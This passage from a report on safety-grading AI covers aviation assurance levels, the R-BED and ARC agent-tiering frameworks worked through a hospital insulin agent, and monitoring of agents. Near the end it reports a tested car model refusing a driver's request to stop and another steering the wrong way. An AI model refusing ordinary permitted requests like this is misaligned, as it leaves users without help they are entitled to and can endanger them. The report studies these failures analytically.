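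If the FAA and EASA set different requirements, manufacturers will have to produce two sets of evidence for the same network. In June 2026 the agencies announced regular leadership reviews to track certification pathways and flight deck automation, according to *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026). The reviews could help the agencies notice differences early, but they do not create a common standard.

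### What regulators have approved

The clearest result so far is the FAA's agreement with Collins Aerospace on a network that advises pilots on cruising altitude. The network would be Level 1 on EASA's scale because the pilot decides whether to follow its advice. Collins described the network's design and operating conditions, its training data and process, and its test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper that sets out how this evidence can satisfy the airworthiness rules for several types of equipment. The FAA made no allowance for the network being only a small part of a larger program.

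An approved issue paper establishes what an applicant must show, but it does not certify a finished product. Bezzecchi and colleagues do not report that a certificate followed.

The date expected for Europe's first approvals has passed. Dubois reported in *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year* (2024) that, according to EASA's AI programme manager in October 2024, the agency's framework would make it possible to certify a Level 1 system in 2025. Bezzecchi and colleagues also expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. In its conference paper of September 2026, EASA says that industry is exploring AI to assist aircrew and lists its own guidance, research and proposals, but it names no approved product. A product may still have been approved without publicity.

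### Is level C too low a limit?

EASA justifies its limit by saying that aviation has little operating experience with learned components and that nobody has yet worked out acceptable ways to meet some of the objectives at the highest levels. The amount of testing required supports this view. By the arithmetic for the "No Entry" sign, developers would need about 1.5 million encounters without a miss to test the target for a major failure condition (level C), and 150 million for a hazardous one (level B). A good simulator might supply 1.5 million encounters, but it is hard to see how anyone could validate a simulator well enough for 150 million.

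The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, is more cautious still. In Halldale's article, it argues that people must remain the only decision-makers and that systems whose reasoning nobody can follow are unsuitable for safety-critical work. Pilots have an interest in keeping that role, but MCAS showed how dangerous it can be when a system acts on a false reading and the crew do not understand why.

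The objection to the limit is that it excludes the functions where learned components would help most. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who all work for aerospace companies, give perception in poor visibility as an example of a problem that conventional engineering cannot readily solve. With an attentive pilot in clear weather, a learned warning system is only a backup and may rate level D. In fog, or with no pilot on board, the same system may be the only means of seeing outside the aircraft. Its failures are then more serious, so the limit excludes it.

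Conventional certification is also based on the harm a system could cause, without credit for the accidents it could prevent. Suppose large helicopters fatally strike power lines ten times in every million flight hours, and a learned system that detects the lines and climbs away would prevent eight of these accidents but cause one new crash through false alarms. Total crashes would fall from ten to three. The rules would still prohibit the system, because one crash per million flight hours is a thousand times the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for a catastrophic condition.

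EASA appears to take this objection seriously. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial summary of the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, an EASA board could lower the required assurance level by one for an application that demonstrably makes operations safer overall. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions, so the helicopter system would not benefit. A function at level B might drop to C, which would bring it within the present limit if EASA applied that limit after the reduction.

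However, the benefit is also an estimate. If the helicopter system prevented only two crashes and caused three, the total would rise from ten to eleven. Developers would need good evidence for both numbers before the system entered service, and a reduced assurance level would give them less of it.

Operating experience could supply some of that evidence. The same summary describes "shadow operations", in which a system runs in real conditions to collect data. A thousand aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year would need ten years without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour, the limit for a hazardous condition. Someone would also have to notice every failure, which is unlikely if a missed sign matters only when the pilot misses it too. For a catastrophic condition, the same fleet would need a thousand years. Experience might justify allowing networks at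 level B, but developers would still need something besides the network's record, such as a conventional backup, for level A.

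## Consequence classes for general-purpose AI agents

Aviation and automotive standards grade components with a defined job, such as moving a stabiliser or finding pedestrians. In an AI agent, a language model decides what to do and does it with software tools, such as a booking system or a database. Of two agents that use the same model, one might answer questions about opening hours while the other changes patients' prescriptions. In 2026, several researchers proposed ways to grade agents. Of these, R-BED (Risk-Based Evaluability Design) most resembles the older schemes, because it starts from how bad a failure could be.

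### R-BED's classes and tiers

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes grading a configured system, meaning a model and its instructions, tools, permissions, data and safeguards. For each way the system could cause harm, assessors choose a consequence class from 1 (low) to 4 (severe) and an exposure from 1 (narrow) to 4 (broad). The scale has no definitions like NASA's "could cause death", so each organisation has to write its own.

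The class describes the harm that could occur without safeguards, so good safeguards do not lower it. Exposure here means how widely a failure could spread, whereas in ISO 26262 it means how often a dangerous situation arises.

Assessors also rate each safeguard. At L0 it merely exists. At L1 someone has reviewed its design, at L2 it has met a target in realistic tests, and at L3 an independent party has verified the results. Six rules then give a monitoring tier, and the first one that matches decides:

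| Rule | Consequence | Other conditions | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Class 3 or 4 | Safeguards below L2, outdated or inconclusive evidence, or detection that may come too late | T1 |
| 2 | Class 4, or irreversible | Verified safeguards, current evidence and fast detection | T2 |
| 3 | Class 3 | Verified safeguards and current evidence | T2 |
| 4 | Class 2 | Exposure 3 or 4, with weak safeguards or evidence | T2 |
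| 5 | Class 2, or class 1 | For class 1 only: broad exposure and weak safeguards | T3 |
| 6 | Anything else | None | T4 |

The tier determines how closely people watch the system and how soon they must authorise it again. Srivastava gives these default values as illustrations:

| Tier | Automatic checks | Human review | Safeguard tests | Longest authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Daily | Weekly | Monthly | 90 days |
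| T2 | Daily | Monthly | Quarterly | 180 days |
| T3 | Weekly | Quarterly | Twice a year | 365 days |
| T4 | Monthly | Yearly | Yearly | 365 days |

A separate yes-or-no test determines how strong the evidence must be. A harm is high-consequence if its severity is high or severe, or if it is irreversible. Safeguards against a high-consequence harm must reach at least L2, and some of the evidence must come from people outside the team that builds or runs the system. The system cannot go into general use while a safety claim about such a harm is unresolved.

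Exposure affects the tier only in classes 1 and 2, so a low exposure rating cannot lower the tier of a severe harm, as it can in ISO 26262.

### An agent that changes hospital orders

Srivastava's only worked example is an invented agent that issues refunds. The rules are harder to apply in a hospital. Suppose a hospital lets an agent read patients' records and change orders for tests, meals and medicines. If the agent postpones a routine blood test, the patient loses a day, which might be class 1. If it orders 100 units of insulin instead of 10, the patient could die, which is class 4.

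At first, the only safeguard is a doctor who approves each change. Nobody has measured how many wrong orders the doctor catches, so this safeguard is below L2 and rule 1 gives T1. Even with daily checks, the agent could not go into general use, because the claim that it cannot cause an overdose is unresolved. R-BED credits human approval only after a test in which someone plants known errors among ordinary cases at a realistic workload. A person's presence alone is not enough. Uber's operator in Tempe, for example, was often looking down.

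The hospital therefore adds a conventional program that rejects any insulin dose the agent orders above the patient's limit. The hospital decides that the program may let through at most one excessive dose in 1,000. To show this with 95% confidence, testers must submit 2,995 excessive doses, and the program must reject every one.

Suppose the agent changes 200 insulin orders a day and one change in 1,000 is a dangerous overdose. Without the program, an overdose would get through every five days on average. With it, one would get through about every 14 years (5,000 days), provided the agent's real mistakes resemble the test cases, which they might not. If the program calculates the limit from the patient's recorded weight, and the agent can edit that record, one wrong entry could cause the program to allow an overdose.

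An independent team then verifies the tests, which brings the program to L3. Rule 2 would now move the agent to T2 if the hospital could detect an overdose quickly enough. But insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar within hours. If staff review dosing errors only once a day, the patient may be harmed before the review, so the agent stays in T1.

The dose limit also cannot detect when the agent should have changed the dose but did not. If a patient stops eating, yesterday's insulin dose may be dangerous even though it is below the limit. A program that caught every such omission would have to calculate the right dose, which is the agent's job. Simple monitors for pedestrian detectors have the same weakness.

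R-BED allows restricted use while a claim is unresolved, but it requires a tested safeguard to stop high-consequence harms from reaching patients. Limiting the agent to 5% of patients would not qualify, because each of those patients would still face the same danger. The hospital could instead have doctors keep adjusting insulin and let the agent handle only blood tests and meals.

### Untested rules

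As Srivastava notes, nobody has tested whether R-BED makes systems safer. The paper lists seven hypotheses for others to test. One is that trained reviewers will agree on which harms are high-consequence more often than chance. The specialists' disagreements in the automotive rating workshop suggest that this needs checking. Another is that using the tiers prevents more harm than monitoring whatever fails most often.

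Srivastava has released no software for the tier rules, and working through them by hand reveals two gaps. If "verified" means L3, a class 4 harm with L2 safeguards, current evidence and fast detection matches none of the first five rules and falls to T4, the least demanding tier. Srivastava probably intends "verified" to mean L2 or higher, but does not state this in the rules.

The other gap affects irreversible harms in class 2, such as showing one patient's file to another patient. When exposure is narrow and safeguards are weak, rule 5 gives T3. Once an independent team has verified the safeguards, rule 2 can give T2, which means stricter monitoring even though protection has improved.

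Both gaps are easy to fix. A trial on a few real systems would probably have exposed them.

R-BED's sources include bank regulators' guidance on checking financial models, statistical bounds on failure rates, and work on safety cases. It does not cite IEC 61508 or any avionics or automotive standard.

### Twelve scores and one tier

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) grades an agent more by its properties than by the consequences of its failures. Assessors score the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, reach into other systems, memory, reversibility and the sensitivity of its data. A score of 3 on any dimension, or full autonomy, puts the agent in Tier 3, the highest. Tier 1 calls for measures such as documentation and audit logs, while Tier 3 may require outside validation and board approval.

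Liu and colleagues also calculate an average score, but it never changes the tier. An average of 1.5 is possible only if at least one dimension scores 2 or more, which already rules out Tier 1. The highest score therefore determines the tier, much as the most severe failure condition determines an aircraft function's level. One dangerous property is enough to raise the tier, even if the other eleven are harmless.

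The drawback is that almost every combination of scores leads to the top tier. Of the 531,441 possible combinations, more than 99% contain a 3, which puts the agent in Tier 3, and only one gives Tier 1. By contrast, half the combinations in the ASIL table are QM. Real agents are not spread evenly over the combinations, but four of the seven example agents are in Tier 3 and none is in Tier 1.

The hospital agent shows what the tiers can miss. These scores apply the published criteria to it and to an assistant that only summarises records:

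| Dimension | Changes insulin orders | Summarises records |
|---|---|---|
| Action authority | 2 or 3 | 1 |
| Reversibility | 3 | 1 |
| Number of people affected by one error | 1 | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | 3 | 3 |
| **Tier** | **3** | **3** |

Both agents are in Tier 3 because patient records are regulated data. No dimension asks whether someone could die.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are also open to interpretation. In their own example, an agent that executes purchases and payments gets a 1 for action authority, a score meant only for read-only or advisory systems. A score of 3, for full authority to execute transactions, would have moved it from Tier 2 to Tier 3.

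ARC draws mainly on AI governance, cybersecurity and banking guidance. It cites SAE's levels of driving automation only as a precedent for grading autonomy. NASA's old software control categories would have been another precedent.

### Measures from safety engineering

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow more directly from safety-critical industries. They surveyed aviation, nuclear power, automotive engineering and process control, and derived four properties to measure:

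| Property | Precedent | How they measure it in agents |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Flight software that always responds in the same way | Run each task five times and compare the results |
| Robustness | Testing aircraft sensors in extreme heat, turbulence and vibration | Rephrase the instructions and make tools fail |
| Predictability | Analysing thousands of possible reactor failures in advance | Compare the agent's stated confidence with its success |
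| Safety | Aviation's limit on catastrophic failures | Count broken rules and weight them by severity |

The current version of the study covers 15 models on 165 general tasks and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks. Over 24 months of model releases, reliability improved much less than accuracy. Agents often failed at tasks they had completed in another run, and some did worse when the same instruction was worded differently. In the airline tasks, newer models broke fewer rules, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

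If an agent completes a task in a fraction *p* of its runs, its consistency score for that task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that succeeds in four of five runs scores only 0.36, while one that fails all five scores a perfect 1. The score is therefore useful only alongside accuracy.

The safety score follows its aviation model less closely. It weights a severe violation four times as heavily as a mild one, whereas aviation's probability limits for minor and catastrophic conditions differ by a factor of a million. An agent that breaks a rule severely in 1% of tasks gets the same score, 0.99, as one that breaks a rule mildly in 4%. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall average so that good results elsewhere cannot mask rare disasters, but the safety score still averages mild and severe violations together.

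They recommend stricter requirements for agents that act without human approval, but set no levels or thresholds. The airline tasks would also be too few to support a strict threshold, because even 130 independent runs without a violation would show only that the violation rate is below 2.3%, with 95% confidence.

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) adapt a different method, used in nuclear power and aerospace, that estimates the likelihood and severity of whole chains of events. They use broad bands instead of exact probabilities because general-purpose AI has little failure history.

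### A level needs a function

Khlaaf raises a more basic objection to giving a general-purpose model an integrity level. A level belongs to a safety function, such as the boiler cut-off. Engineers can define that function only once they know the hazards, and they can't identify the hazards without knowing where and how people will use the system. A language model has no single task, and its possible uses are too numerous to analyse.

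Khlaaf compares this with aircraft certification, where authorities approve a particular design against particular requirements, not a "generic" vehicle. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025), in *What's Your Context*, likewise warn that general-purpose AI can exceed the limits of assurance methods designed for specific contexts.

Even if an agent had a defined function, careful development would give less assurance than it does for conventional software. Khlaaf points out that the design of a machine learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns.

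AI developers set thresholds for whole models in their safety frameworks, such as Critical Capability Levels and AI Safety Levels. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) calls these a potential analogue of safety integrity levels. However, integrity levels grade the consequences of a function failing, whereas capability thresholds concern what a model could enable even when it works exactly as asked, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A model below every capability threshold could therefore still order a fatal insulin dose, and one above a threshold might safely reschedule blood tests. The thresholds also need to be justified. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer for not explaining why a risk score of 5 is acceptable in an example where safeguards reduce the score from 49.

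### Grading the deployment

Part of Khlaaf's solution is to grade each deployment instead of the model, with a separate risk assessment for each intended use within a stated operational design domain. R-BED also grades the configured system, and *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) calls for arguments about the whole system, whether the AI in it is narrow or general-purpose.

The reply works well for severity. The same model can have very different consequence classes when it drafts letters and when it changes insulin orders. The reply also works for unwanted actions that a conventional program can block, because the hospital can test the program's dose limit without knowing how the model was trained.

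It works less well when the domain is hard to specify. The SMIRK group could limit its pedestrian detector to clear daylight on a country road. The hospital can restrict its agent to one ward, but it cannot list everything that doctors, patients and other hospitals might write in a record.

Grading each deployment separately can also hide a shared weakness. If a hundred hospitals use the same model, each may correctly describe its own exposure as narrow, but an update that makes the model confuse two medicines would affect all of them on the same day.

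### The car that refused to stop

Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, show that a carmaker cannot settle everything by grading its own system. They tested Talk2Drive, open-source research software that transcribes a driver's speech, uses a language model to choose an action, and sends the corresponding command to the car. They spoke 30 commands to each of four models in a test setup.

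When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo answered that it could not assist with that request. The other three models chose to stop. In another test, the driver asked to slow down and move right, but the speech software returned no text, and Claude Opus 4.5 ordered a lane change to the left.

Response times were also a problem:

| Model | Average response | Slowest response | Distance covered at 50 km/h during the slowest |
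|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 64 m |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 63 m |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 73 m |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s (model only) | 105 s | 1.5 km |

Thirty commands are enough to show that these failures can happen, but too few to show how often they do. All four models also have successors that may behave differently, and the carmaker cannot tell how from tests of the old models.

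Grading the deployment correctly distinguishes a car whose driver can brake if the model refuses a request from a taxi without pedals, where nobody could correct the refusal. But a higher grade requires stronger evidence, and much of it is held by the supplier, who chose the training data and trained the model to refuse some requests. ISO/PAS 8800 suggests shaping a model's behaviour through rewards during training, which a carmaker using another company's closed model can seldom do.

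A carmaker can write an instruction such as "never refuse a request to stop", but must rely on the model to follow it. R-BED would not count this as a safeguard, because limits on an agent must be enforced outside the model. The carmaker can also test the model and choose a faster one. Under R-BED, a major change to the model invalidates any test result that depends critically on the model, so the carmaker must repeat those tests. This works only if the supplier announces its changes, and R-BED has no rule for small changes that add up.

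The carmaker could reduce its dependence on the supplier by adding a conventional program that reacts to the word "stop" without using the model. That program would handle "Stop here please", but not "Pull in behind the blue van". It might also brake on a motorway because a passenger said, "We should stop at my mother's on the way home."
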